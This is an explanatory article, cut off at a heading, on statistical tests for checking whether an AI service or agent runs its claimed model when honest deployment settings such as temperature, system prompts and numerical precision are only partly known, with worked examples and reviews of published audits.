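# Testing whether an AI agent deviated from its claimed policy when that policy is only partly known

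## What the verifier knows and what can go wrong

Model verification means checking from outside whether an AI service runs the model its operator claims. The verifier may be a customer, a marketplace or a regulator. The price customers pay depends on the model, and large language models cost more to run than small ones, so an operator can save money by quietly sending some or all requests to a smaller model. The substitutes considered in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) include a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy of the claimed model, a retrained variant, and a model from another developer.

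Many of these services are now agents, programs in which a language model acts by calling tools such as a calendar, a search engine or a command line. An agent may act differently each time it is given the same task, so the verifier cannot check a single action against a known right answer. It can instead compare the agent's policy, meaning the probability distribution over its outputs or actions for a given input, with a reference policy that represents honest behavior.

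To get a reference policy, the verifier needs a trustworthy copy of the claimed model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the verifier can run the model itself. If the model is closed, the verifier has to use the developer's own service. In either case, the verifier chooses the tasks and sees the agent's actions, but does not see how the operator has set up the model. Two honest operators can set up identical weights differently and so produce different policies, which causes nearly every difficulty in this subject.

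### From a prompt to a random action

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a given input, the network computes one score for every token that could come next. These scores are called logits. The serving software divides each logit z by a number T, the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T), with the sum running over all options b.

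The software then draws one option at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats this for the next token. A tool call is a short run of such tokens that spells out the tool's name and its arguments.

Suppose an agent chooses once among three tools, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the agent picks A with probability 7.39/11.11, or about 0.665. The other temperatures work the same way.

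| Agent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Honest, temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Honest, temperature 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 |
| Deviating | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

A low temperature concentrates the choices on the most likely option and a high one spreads them out, but no positive temperature changes which options are more likely than others. The deviating agent picks A as often as the honest agent does at temperature 1, but swaps the shares of B and C. A verifier who counted only calls to A would miss this, while one who also compared B and C would see an order that these logits cannot produce at any positive temperature.

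Real agents have stable preferences of this kind. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave seven language models ten groups of five interchangeable tools and found that they chose very unevenly, with some models almost always picking the same provider. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such preferences to test an agent's identity. The verifier gives the agent 20 tasks, each with several equivalent tools, and repeats each task 50 times with the tools in shuffled order. It then compares how often the agent picks each tool with how often a reference copy does. The three-tool example is a toy version of one such task.

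### What an honest operator may change

Deployment settings are choices an honest operator may make without changing the model. The main ones are the system prompt, the temperature, penalties, the reasoning mode, numerical precision and the serving software. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that operators usually do not document these settings.

The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's request. It is part of the input, so changing it changes the logits themselves, and no simple formula predicts how. Wang and colleagues kept the weights and sampling of five small open models fixed and varied the system message, from a single blank space to a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing, an established test that compares text completions, wrongly concluded that the model was a different one in 10 of 15 cases, including three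 of the five in which the system message was only a blank space. The test on tool choices erred in 1 of 15.

That is encouraging for anyone auditing agents, but prompts can still affect tool choice. When Blankenstein and colleagues reworded the system prompt for GPT-3.5, an older model, the shares of some tools changed drastically, while those of other groups of tools barely changed.

The table shows the effect of temperature. In the same work on GPT-3.5, raising it from 0 to 2 softened the extreme preferences but left the overall pattern of choices similar. Many operators also apply a cutoff, which discards the least likely options before sampling. A common one, top-p, keeps the smallest set of options whose probabilities add up to at least p. For the three-tool agent at temperature 1, a cutoff of p = 0.9 would keep A and B, which together reach 0.910, and the agent would never call C. If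 the verifier's reference copy used this cutoff but an honest operator did not, the verifier would regard any call to C as impossible, even though the operator's agent would make one call in eleven to C.

Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, so that the model repeats itself less. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount. If the three-tool agent has just called A, and a presence penalty of 1.5 applies to A's name, the logits become 0.5, 1 and 0 and the probabilities become 0.307, 0.506 and 0.186, making B the most likely choice. Unlike a temperature, a penalty can reorder the options, and it makes the policy depend on what the agent did before. Mei and colleagues found a presence penalty of about 1.5 on a model developer's own service, which nobody would suspect of substituting a different model.

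In a reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate text before it acts. The probability of an action is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, weighted by how likely each piece was. Switching the mode off removes this averaging, so the model acts on the prompt alone. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran six published tests on honest services with the same claimed model, and three of the tests rejected every audit of the services that had reasoning switched off.

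Precision is the number of bits that the hardware uses for each number. Rounding the weights to fewer bits saves memory but changes the logits slightly. If this moved C's logit from 0 to 0.1, C's probability would rise from 0.090 to 0.099. Researchers disagree about whether serving such a copy is honest. Cai and colleagues treat an undisclosed 8-bit copy as a substitution, whereas Mei and colleagues include 8-bit and even some 4-bit copies among the legitimate ways to serve a model. The answer depends on what the operator promised, not on statistics, so a verifier has to decide it before testing anything.

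Serving software and hardware can change a model's output even when every visible setting agrees, because different programs and chips add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Cai and colleagues asked several commercial services and a local copy for the most probable token at each step, which removes the random draw. The outputs never matched exactly for two small open models over 100 prompts.

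### An accusation as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test uses observations to decide whether to reject a claim, called the null hypothesis or null. Here, the null is that the operator serves the model honestly. If the observations would be too unusual under the null, the verifier rejects it, which amounts to an accusation. The false accusation rate is the probability that the test rejects the null when the operator is honest. Power is the probability that it rejects the null when the operator did deviate, so a test with low power misses many deviations. The level is the highest false accusation rate the verifier will accept, often 5%, and it has to be fixed in advance.

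Suppose a verifier believes that the honest agent runs at temperature 1. The verifier watches 100 independent choices, each in a fresh session with the same task, and counts the calls to C. An honest agent makes 9 on average. The chance of 15 or more is 3.4%, and the chance of 14 or more is 6.5%, so at the 5% level the verifier accuses the agent if it makes 15 or more. The deviating agent makes about 24 on average and reaches 15 with probability 99%, which is the power of the test.

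Many tests report a p-value, the probability under the null of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Seventeen calls to C would give a p-value of 0.008. The p-value is not the probability that the operator is honest, which also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 operators deviate in the way described. Even when the honest policy is known exactly, this test would flag nearly all 50 along with about 32 honest operators, so roughly two in five of those flagged would be honest.

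A simple null hypothesis specifies one distribution completely. One example is that the agent chooses with probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Another is the null that Cai and colleagues state for the general problem, that the operator's output distribution equals that of the specified model on the prompts in question. A composite null specifies only that the distribution belongs to a set, for example that the agent has logits 2, 1 and 0 and runs at one of the three temperatures in the table. The test then has to keep its false accusation rate below the significance level for every distribution in the set.

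A null hypothesis is misspecified if it leaves out the distribution that an honest operator produces. Suppose the operator in the example is honest but runs at temperature 1.5. The expected number of calls to C is then 14.8, and the chance of making 15 or more and being wrongly flagged is 52%, not the 3.4% that the verifier believes. An honest operator at temperature 0.5 would make one or two calls to C and would almost never be flagged. A mistake about temperature can therefore cause many false accusations or almost none, depending on its direction and on what the verifier counts.

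The composite null fixes this by also protecting the operator at temperature 1.5. The verifier must then wait for 22 calls to C before accusing, which lowers the power against the deviating agent from 99% to 75%. Part of that loss comes from counting only calls to C. At all three temperatures the honest agent calls B more often than C, while the deviating agent calls C more often than B. A verifier who compared the two counts could protect all three honest operators and still catch the deviating agent more than 99% of the time. Not knowing a setting reduces power substantially when the deviation looks like something the setting could produce, but only slightly otherwise.

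### How much evidence one action carries

When the verifier has a specific deviation in mind, the natural measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed action under the alternative divided by its probability under the null. Here the null is the honest policy p at temperature 1, and the alternative is the deviating policy q. The ratio q/p is 1 for a call to A, 0.37 for B and 2.72 for C. For independent actions the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. With natural logarithms, evidence is measured in nats. Each call to C adds one nat of evidence for deviation, each call to B subtracts one, and a call to A doesn't change the total.

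Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, for two fully specified distributions, no test with the same false accusation rate has more power than one based on this ratio. The ratio also averages to exactly 1 when the null is true (0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0.37 + 0.090 × 2.72), which makes it the basic example of an e-value, a measure of evidence. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) covers e-values at length.

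The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of this logarithmic evidence when the actions really come from q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) ).

For the deviating agent, the divergence is 0.245 − 0.090, or about 0.155 nats per action. Twenty actions supply about 3.1 nats on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 22. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are identical. It is infinite if q allows an action that p rules out, as with the cutoff that forbade tool C. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) proves that no e-value against p can have an expected logarithm under q larger than this divergence. A verifier who does not know either p or q will collect less evidence.

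The order of the two distributions matters in this formula, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Total variation distance is one:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ | p(a) − q(a) |.

The total variation distance between p and q is the share of probability that would have to move from some options to others to turn p into q. Blankenstein and colleagues use this distance to measure how far a model's tool choices are from an even split. When a test observes only one action, its power can exceed its false accusation rate by at most this distance. The distance between p and q is 0.155, and the divergence is also 0.155 by a coincidence of the chosen logits.

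Honest agents can also differ from the reference policy. Measured against the policy at temperature 1, an honest agent at temperature 1.5 has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.028 nats and a total variation distance of 0.10. At temperature 0.5, the figures are 0.116 nats and 0.20. The honest agent at 0.5 is farther from the reference than the deviating agent by total variation, but nearer by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A verifier who wants to allow small differences from a single reference policy must therefore choose a measure before setting a tolerance. Under total variation, any tolerance wide enough to accept the honest agent at 0.5 would also accept this deviating agent.

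### Another model, other settings or a fault

A correct rejection shows that the observed policy differs from every policy in the null, but not why. Wang and colleagues note that a significant difference in tool choice in their own test does not prove substitution or misconduct, because the serving configuration can also cause such a difference. Three explanations remain possible, and they call for quite different responses.

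The operator may have used another model, though not necessarily to deceive. For example, Anthropic runs automated checks on requests to its Claude Fable models and sends some blocked requests, such as those about offensive hacking, to a less capable model. It notifies the user and labels the response with the name of the model that answered. A verifier who ignored the labels would find a mixture of two policies and might report a substitution that Anthropic had already disclosed.

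The operator may also have changed the settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes two such changes to its coding agent. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut waiting times. In April it added a system-prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. One of its evaluations later showed a 3% drop. Users noticed the agent seemed less capable, and the company reversed both changes.

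The same document describes a change made on March 26 that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The company's engineers, with full access to the system, needed over a week to find the cause. A verifier who saw only the agent's actions could have detected the change in behavior but could not have told whether it came from this bug or a weaker model. Auditing the bare model through Anthropic's programming interface (API), which the company says was unaffected, would not have revealed the change in the agent's policy.

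Some cases fit none of the three explanations neatly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, one day after releasing Claude Fable 5, had withdrawn a policy that covertly limited the model's use for AI research. The model's name was accurate and there was no fault, yet customers had reason to feel misled. A test of model identity checks only whether an operator serves the claimed model, not whether it has disclosed how the model will behave.

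Evidence from outside the policy can narrow the possible explanations. Services usually report how many input tokens they billed, and a verifier can count the tokens in the same request locally. A constant surplus in the billed count suggests a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues found such a surplus on five of the nine services they examined through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. On four of the five, their tool-choice test accepted the claimed model while Model Equality Testing rejected it, which is consistent with the claimed model running behind an added prompt. On the fifth, which had 25 extra tokens, both tests rejected the claimed model, which could mean a longer prompt or a different model. The operators had not disclosed what they were running, so the added-prompt explanation for the first four is unconfirmed.

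## Two wordings of one question: how a small mismatch becomes a near-certain accusation

In the three-tool example, the verifier assumed temperature 1 and, after 100 actions, had a 52% chance of accusing an honest operator who ran at 1.5. Collecting more actions raises the test's power, and if the reference policy is exactly right, the false accusation rate stays at the level the verifier chose. If the reference is slightly wrong, the false accusation rate rises too, approaching 100% as more actions are collected.

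### A question about R. A. Fisher

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and then asked the same question with "R.A." instead of "RA". Across 168,700 answers to each wording, the share of "Yes" was about 0.870 for "RA" and 0.948 for "R.A.". A test of whether the two shares are equal gave a p-value of practically zero.

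The paper describes the variant inconsistently. In the text, the dots are the only change, but in the caption of the first figure, the variant also ends with "Was he a great man?". If the caption is right, the new ending may account for some of the jump. Most readers would still consider the two questions the same, and the argument relies only on that.

It doesn't take 168,700 answers to run into trouble. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to reject with probability 90%, the number of answers needed per wording is approximately

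n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors at which the test rejects, and 1.28 is the extra margin needed for it to reject 90% of the time. For shares of 0.870 and 0.948, the formula gives 10.5 × 0.162 / 0.0061, or about 280 answers per wording. With 100 answers per wording the chance of rejection is about 48%, and with 500 it is about 99%. Detecting even a difference a tenth as large, 0.870 against 0.878, would take only about 38,000 answers, less than a quarter of what Acharyya and colleagues collected.

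Newer and larger models can respond more consistently to reworded prompts. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found near-perfect agreement across four equivalent wordings of clinical tasks for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but much less for weaker open models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with paraphrases on four models and detected no statistically reliable shift in their choices. Responses to open-ended tasks seem less stable. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of imaginary creatures, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 on the original prompt and 6.57 on one paraphrase, though with ten responses per paraphrase some of that gap may be chance. None of these studies shows that two wordings ever produce exactly the same distribution. A study that detects no shift only limits how large it could be, and a verifier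 with a bigger sample may still find one.

### Why more data make it worse

Let p be the reference policy and h the policy of an honest operator, and suppose they differ. For each number of observations n, the verifier has a test that rejects data from p with probability at most 5%. The test's power against h is the probability that it rejects data from h. Because the honest operator's data come from h, this is also the rate at which the verifier falsely accuses the operator. If the tests are consistent against h, meaning that their power tends to 1 as n grows, then the false accusation rate tends to 1 as well.

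The proof is little more than a change of labels, but the result matters because consistent tests are easy to build. Let S be the set of actions that are more likely under h than under p. The probability of S then differs between the two policies by exactly their total variation distance, δ. Suppose the verifier accuses when the share of actions in S exceeds its expected value under p by more than δ/2. For n independent actions, Hoeffding's 1963 inequality bounds both the chance of accusing under p and the chance of not accusing under h by exp(−nδ²/2), which falls to zero as n grows for any δ above zero. For the honest agent at temperature 1.5, S consists of tools B and C and δ is about 0.10, so after 1,000 actions this test accuses the agent with probability above 99%.

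Lu and colleagues call this the budget paradox. In their tests on honest coding agents, the rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four.

The likelihood ratio shows how fast the false evidence builds up. Suppose the verifier suspects a substitute whose tool choices happen to match those of the honest agent at temperature 1.5. Each call to A then subtracts 0.167 nats of evidence for substitution, each call to B adds 0.166, and each call to C adds 0.499. When the honest agent at 1.5 makes the choices, the average is

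0.563 × (−0.167) + 0.289 × 0.166 + 0.148 × 0.499 ≈ 0.028 nats per action.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two temperatures. A likelihood ratio of 100 corresponds to 4.6 nats, which the average log-likelihood ratio reaches after about 165 actions. If the agent had run at temperature 1, the chance of seeing a ratio of 100 or more at that point would be at most 1%. The verifier would consider this strong evidence of deviation, even though it came entirely from a wrong guess about temperature. The divergence between the two wordings of the Fisher question is similar, at 0.034 nats per answer.

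A stricter level delays the accusation but doesn't prevent it. Requiring a ratio of 10,000 instead of 100 doubles the wait to about 330 actions, and a ratio of a million triples it to about 496. In the Fisher example, tightening the level from 5% to one in a million raises the number of answers needed per wording from 280 to only about 1,000. The delays are this short because the false evidence grows in proportion to the data, while the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of the strictness.

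The verifier could instead make the level stricter as the data grow. If the level shrank faster than exp(−0.028n), the honest agent at 1.5 would be safe. If it also shrank more slowly than exp(−0.155n), the test would still catch the deviating agent from the earlier example, whose divergence from the reference is 0.155 nats. But choosing a rate between those two amounts to setting a tolerance, which requires knowing how far honest policies can lie from the reference, and the verifier still lacks that knowledge.

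The honest agent is accused because the test is consistent against this particular difference. If the verifier instead computes the likelihood ratio for the deviating agent that swaps B and C, the honest agent at temperature 1.5 is cleared as data accumulate. It still calls B more often than C, so the log-likelihood ratio falls by 0.14 nats per action on average. This works because the verifier knows how temperature can and cannot change the order of the tools. Nobody has a similar rule for a change of wording or a hidden system prompt.

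### Testing against a set of harmless wordings

Without such a rule, the verifier can try out harmless changes and see how much they move the answers. Acharyya and colleagues replace the simple null, that the tested wording has the same rate of "Yes" as the original, with a composite null, that its rate is one that some harmless rewording could produce. Nobody knows the rates in that set beforehand, so the test has to estimate them:

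1. The user writes down a set of wordings that should count as equivalent. For Fisher, the set varied his title, the spelling of his name, the verb ("was a" or "worked as a") and the profession ("statistician" or "biostatistician").
2. A small pilot estimates the range of rates. In the experiment it took 20 wordings with 50 answers each.
3. From that range and the total budget, an algorithm chooses the number of wordings m, the number of answers per wording r, and a tolerance ε. Among the choices that appear to respect the level, it takes the one with the highest guaranteed average power.
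4. The test draws m wordings at random, asks each one r times and records the share of "Yes". It also asks the tested wording r times.
5. It finds the sampled wording whose share is closest to that of the tested wording, and rejects only if the gap exceeds ε.

In an audit, the verifier would vary the settings of the reference copy and test the operator's agent against the results. For the three-tool agent, the rates of calls to C at temperatures 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are 0.016, 0.090 and 0.148. The deviating agent's rate is 0.245, which is 0.097 from the nearest of these. With ε = 0.03 and enough data, the test therefore rejects it. The test accepts the honest agent running at temperature 1.5, however long the audit lasts.

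On the Fisher question, the test greatly reduced rejections of the dotted spelling. It kept power against a question that called Fisher a eugenicist, which he also was, but had less power against one that called him a geneticist. It should have less power there because "geneticist" is closer to the harmless set.

The protection also keeps the test from detecting some deviations. In one run the estimated range was 0.898 to 1 and the algorithm chose ε = 0.085, so the test would accept almost any rate above about 0.81 and would very likely pass a substitute that answered "Yes" every time.

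### Rewordings or repeats

The number of wordings controls false accusations. Suppose the harmless rates are spread evenly between a and b. The worst case is an honest rate at one end of the range, where a sampled wording lands within ε of it with probability ε/(b − a). The chance that all m wordings miss is

(1 − ε/(b − a))^m.

For a range of width 0.10, keeping this below 5% takes 14 wordings at ε = 0.02, 29 at ε = 0.01 and 59 at ε = 0.005. The test needs a small tolerance to detect small deviations, but a small tolerance requires many wordings.

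Extra wordings also do harm if the verifier estimates their rates badly. The test accepts whenever any one sampled rate is close to the tested one, and more wordings make it more likely that one estimate is close by accident. Acharyya and colleagues bound the probability of a large estimation error by 2m/√r, where m is the number of wordings and r is the number of repeats per wording, so the bound shrinks only if r grows faster than the square of m. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 314,000 answers per wording for 14 wordings, or 4.4 million in total, and 39 million in total for 29 wordings.

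The bound is cautious, and the experiment does not quite meet it. With a budget of five million answers, the algorithm chose 26 wordings and 192,307 answers to each, which makes 2m/√r about 0.119. That alone exceeds the experiment's 10% level. The test behaved well in practice at that budget, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

Generating the experiment's pool of more than 20 million one-word answers from a small model took about 100 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200. An agent's action costs more than a one-word answer, and the tool-choice audit that Wang and colleagues designed uses 1,000 actions in total.

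A follow-up by two of the same researchers, Helm and Priebe's *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), seems to give the opposite advice. They had language models play shoppers and asked whether they would buy a product. They split 50 wordings of a wish to buy sneakers into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half. Both halves described the same product, yet in some configurations standard tests at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis of no preference more than 80% of the time, and more repeats raised that rate. The tests treated the shoppers as independent, but an odd wording pushed many of them in the same direction.

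Their remedy is to treat each wording as one unit of evidence. It averages the difference between two messages for each wording, then randomly flips the signs of these differences many times to see how large an average could arise by chance. In this test, using more wordings raised power more than repeating each wording more often. For one 14-billion-parameter Mistral model with 50 shoppers, 20 wordings with 5 repeats gave a power of 1.00, against 0.49 for 5 wordings with 20 repeats. Part of that gap comes from the method itself, since five wordings allow only 32 patterns of signs and the smallest exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, just above 5%.

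The two recommendations are consistent because the tests handle noisy estimates differently. Averaging over wordings smooths out the noise, but noise can distort the result of a search for the nearest wording. The averaging test still has a serious gap for auditing, because a hidden system prompt can shift the operator's answers in the same direction under every wording the verifier tries, and flipping signs does not protect against that.

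### What the sampled set leaves out

Whether the test wrongly accuses an honest agent depends on whether the sampled set covers honest behavior. In the three-tool example, an honest agent at temperature 0.75 calls C with probability 0.052. This is 0.036 from the nearest sampled rate, so with ε = 0.03 the test eventually accuses the agent, even though 0.75 lies between two temperatures that the verifier sampled. The null is again misspecified, and the proof above applies. Adding 0.75 to the sample fixes this case, but a verifier can't fill the gaps between system prompts in the same way, because they don't lie on a line. The formula for m also assumes that harmless rates are spread evenly, but Acharyya and colleagues' own histogram of the Fisher rates shows that they were not.

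The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it holds the false accusation rate to the chosen level only in the limit, as the numbers of wordings and repeats both grow. With few wordings or repeats, some of the test's apparent power may come from excess false accusations, as Acharyya and colleagues acknowledge.

Finally, the method handles only answers with two possible values. An agent's choice among three tools must first be reduced to a yes-or-no question, which can discard the evidence, as counting only calls to A would for the deviating agent. For free text, Acharyya and colleagues show that the problem exists but leave the remedy to future work. When they applied a standard test to longer answers from a small Gemma model, the difference between "RA" and "R.A." again led to too many rejections.

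### Known-harmless controls in drug safety

Medical researchers met the same problem earlier. A study of health records compares patients who took a drug with patients who did not, and the groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the drug. Adding more patients does not remove the resulting bias. To measure it, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, ran three standard study designs on drugs believed not to cause the harm in question. At the 5% level, 17 of 34 such drugs showed a significant effect under one design, and 33 of 46 under each of the other two.

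They then used these harmless drugs, known as negative controls, to estimate the null. They fitted a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the biases, and judged a new drug by

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²),

where y is the logarithm of its estimated effect and s is the standard error. More patients shrink s but not σ, so a large sample can no longer turn a small bias into overwhelming evidence. After this calibration, the three designs flagged 2 of 34, 5 of 46 and 3 of 46 harmless drugs. The antidepressant sertraline had appeared to double the odds of stomach bleeding, with a p-value below 0.001. Its calibrated p-value was 0.71.

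Calibration again creates a blind region. For the design used in that sertraline comparison, μ was 0.90 and σ was 0.35, so even in an infinitely large study the odds ratio would have to reach about 4.9 to be significant. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (Curman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) had nearly 400,000 matched pairs of patients and an average bias of only about 2%, but calibration still widened its 95% interval for one skin disease from 1.13–1.27 to 1.00–1.37.

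Correcting for repeated looks at the data does not solve the problem. In a later study of vaccine monitoring, *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) made monthly checks of 93 outcomes that an influenza vaccine should not cause. In a comparison with earlier patients, 28.0% of the outcomes they could analyze raised a false alarm. Correcting for the repeated looks reduced this to 18.3%, and adding calibration reduced it to 5.4%. A second design, which compared each patient with themselves at other times, had so little bias that it hardly needed calibrating.

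A verifier could copy this approach by auditing many services known to be honest and treating the next operator as drawn from the same population. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the method assumes, among other things, that bias is normally distributed. *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) found that severe departures from this assumption can raise the false-alarm rate above the chosen level, that calibration can substantially increase the number of real effects missed, and that routine use was premature. The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over the population, so an honest operator with unusual settings may face a far higher risk, whereas the composite null of Acharyya and colleagues is meant to protect every member of the harmless set.

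## The 2024 audit of 31 Llama endpoints: allowing for two numerical precisions

The simplest composite null is a short list of policies that all count as honest. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a list of two to audit companies that served Meta's openly published Llama models in the summer of 2024. Their method was an early step beyond testing against a single reference, and later researchers often use it as a baseline. It is the text test that Wang and colleagues found so sensitive to changes in the system message.

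### Measuring the distance between two sets of texts

The verifier sends the same prompts to the operator's service and to a local copy of the model, and collects a sample of completions from each. It then runs a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The verifier needs only samples from the local copy, not its probabilities.

Counting how often each answer occurs, as one would for three tools, doesn't work for long texts, because a completion of 50 tokens may never occur twice. The test therefore needs a measure of partial similarity, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues chose a kernel, based on the Hamming distance, that counts the positions at which two texts have the same character. "Cat" and "car" score 2 because they agree in two positions, and "cat" scores 3 with itself.

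The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns these scores into a distance between distributions P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

Here k is the kernel, E is an average, x and x′ are independent completions from P, and y and y′ are independent completions from Q. Suppose the reference produces "cat" or "car" with equal probability and the operator's service always produces "cat". On average, two reference texts match in 2.5 positions, two operator texts match in 3, and a reference text and an operator text match in 2.5. The MMD is therefore 2.5 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 0.5. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

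With this kernel, the MMD is also the sum, over all positions and characters, of the squared difference in frequency. This makes the MMD fast to compute, but it ignores how characters combine. The MMD is zero between a service that writes "in" or "at" with equal probability and one that writes "it" or "an" with equal probability, although they never produce the same word. The kernel is also sensitive to alignment, so if one service writes "cat" and another puts a space before it, no position matches.

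Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that counts only identical texts. With enough data it can detect any difference, but small samples contain too few duplicates. In their simulations, the Hamming kernel needed the fewest samples to detect almost every kind of alteration.

### From a distance to a p-value

Two samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the verifier can draw both samples from the reference, compute the MMD and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the one observed. Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for their main results, which required many reference completions.

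A permutation test avoids the extra sampling. The verifier pools the two samples, then repeatedly divides the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD. If both samples came from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "operator" are interchangeable, so the original MMD should be typical of the recomputed values.

For example, suppose the operator's service returned "cat" three times and the reference returned "car" three times. Six texts can form two labeled groups of three in 20 ways, and only the actual split and the same split with its labels swapped give an MMD this large. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so three texts from each side can never justify an accusation at the 5% level. With five from each side, the same pattern gives a p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008.

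### Two honest precisions and one rule

Meta published the weights, but an operator still has to choose a numerical precision. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 280 gigabytes at 32 bits and 140 at 16 bits, which is a reason to prefer 16. Gao and colleagues accepted both precisions as common practice and treated anything lower as a deviation.

The model's outputs differ slightly between 16-bit and 32-bit precision. The Hamming test rarely detected this difference with 10 completions per prompt, but some of the other tests detected it every time once they had enough samples. A verifier who used only the 32-bit reference and kept collecting data could therefore accuse an honest 16-bit operator, as expected from the argument in the previous section.

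The remedy is to test the operator's sample against each reference separately, obtaining p-values p₁ (32-bit) and p₂ (16-bit), and to reject only if both are below the level α. Suppose the operator is honest and runs at 16 bits. The rule can accuse it only if the 16-bit test rejects, and that test is wrong with probability at most α. So

P(p₁ < α and p₂ < α) ≤ P(p₂ < α) ≤ α.

The same argument works with p₁ for an honest 32-bit operator. The proof doesn't require the two tests to be independent, which matters because they share the operator's sample. It extends to any number of admissible references without a correction for multiple testing, and the verifier doesn't need to know which reference is correct. In the three-tool example, the verifier who waited for 22 calls to tool C was following this rule, since 22 calls are enough to reject all three temperatures.

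The guarantee covers only the policies on the list. If a company runs some servers at 32 bits and others at 16, its outputs come from a mixture of the two policies, which is not on the list. This hardly matters here, because the MMD between an even mixture and either reference is a quarter of the MMD between the two references. It would matter more if the listed policies were far apart.

Sometimes the verifier can shorten the list. Zhang, Rando and colleagues do this in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* with the log-probabilities that some services return with their answers. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same constant, so the verifier can search for a constant that shifts them back to values a given number format can represent. Twenty log-probabilities from a single request are enough to tell 32-bit numbers from two 16-bit formats and an 8-bit one.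 The method identifies the format of the logits, which may differ from that of the stored weights.

### What the rule costs in power

The rule detects a deviation only if both tests do, so its power cannot exceed that of the weaker test. If each test has a power of 80%, the combined power is between 60% and 80%, depending on how often both tests miss the deviation.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power by running it on altered copies of the models in place of the operator's endpoint. The alterations were rounding to 4 or 8 bits and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern that lets the operator recognize its own text later. The table gives the power on Wikipedia prompts with 10 completions each.

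| Alteration | Null and level | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 32-bit only, 5% | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit | 32- or 16-bit, 1% | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit | 32-bit only, 5% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 8-bit | 32- or 16-bit, 1% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Watermark | 32-bit only, 5% | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
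| Watermark | 32- or 16-bit, 1% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Large distortions remain easy to detect, but subtle ones become nearly undetectable. The second reference is only part of the cause. The significance level also fell from 5% to 1%, and the single-reference figures are averages over ten sets of prompts, while the two-reference figures come from one set. The published results don't separate these effects.

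The paper's best-known figure, a median power of 77.4%, comes from a simulation that was easier than the audit. It covered five models at the 5% level, with a single 32-bit reference and texts compared token by token. The audit had to compare characters, which lowers power, because commercial services often return plain text. The simulation also counted the 16-bit copy as an alteration to be detected, whereas the audit treated it as honest.

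More data can restore the lost power. For Llama-3 8B with the single reference, going from 10 to 50 completions per prompt raised the power against the 8-bit copy from 0.30 to 0.96. But more data would also make the test more likely to wrongly flag any honest operator whose settings are missing from the list.

### The audit

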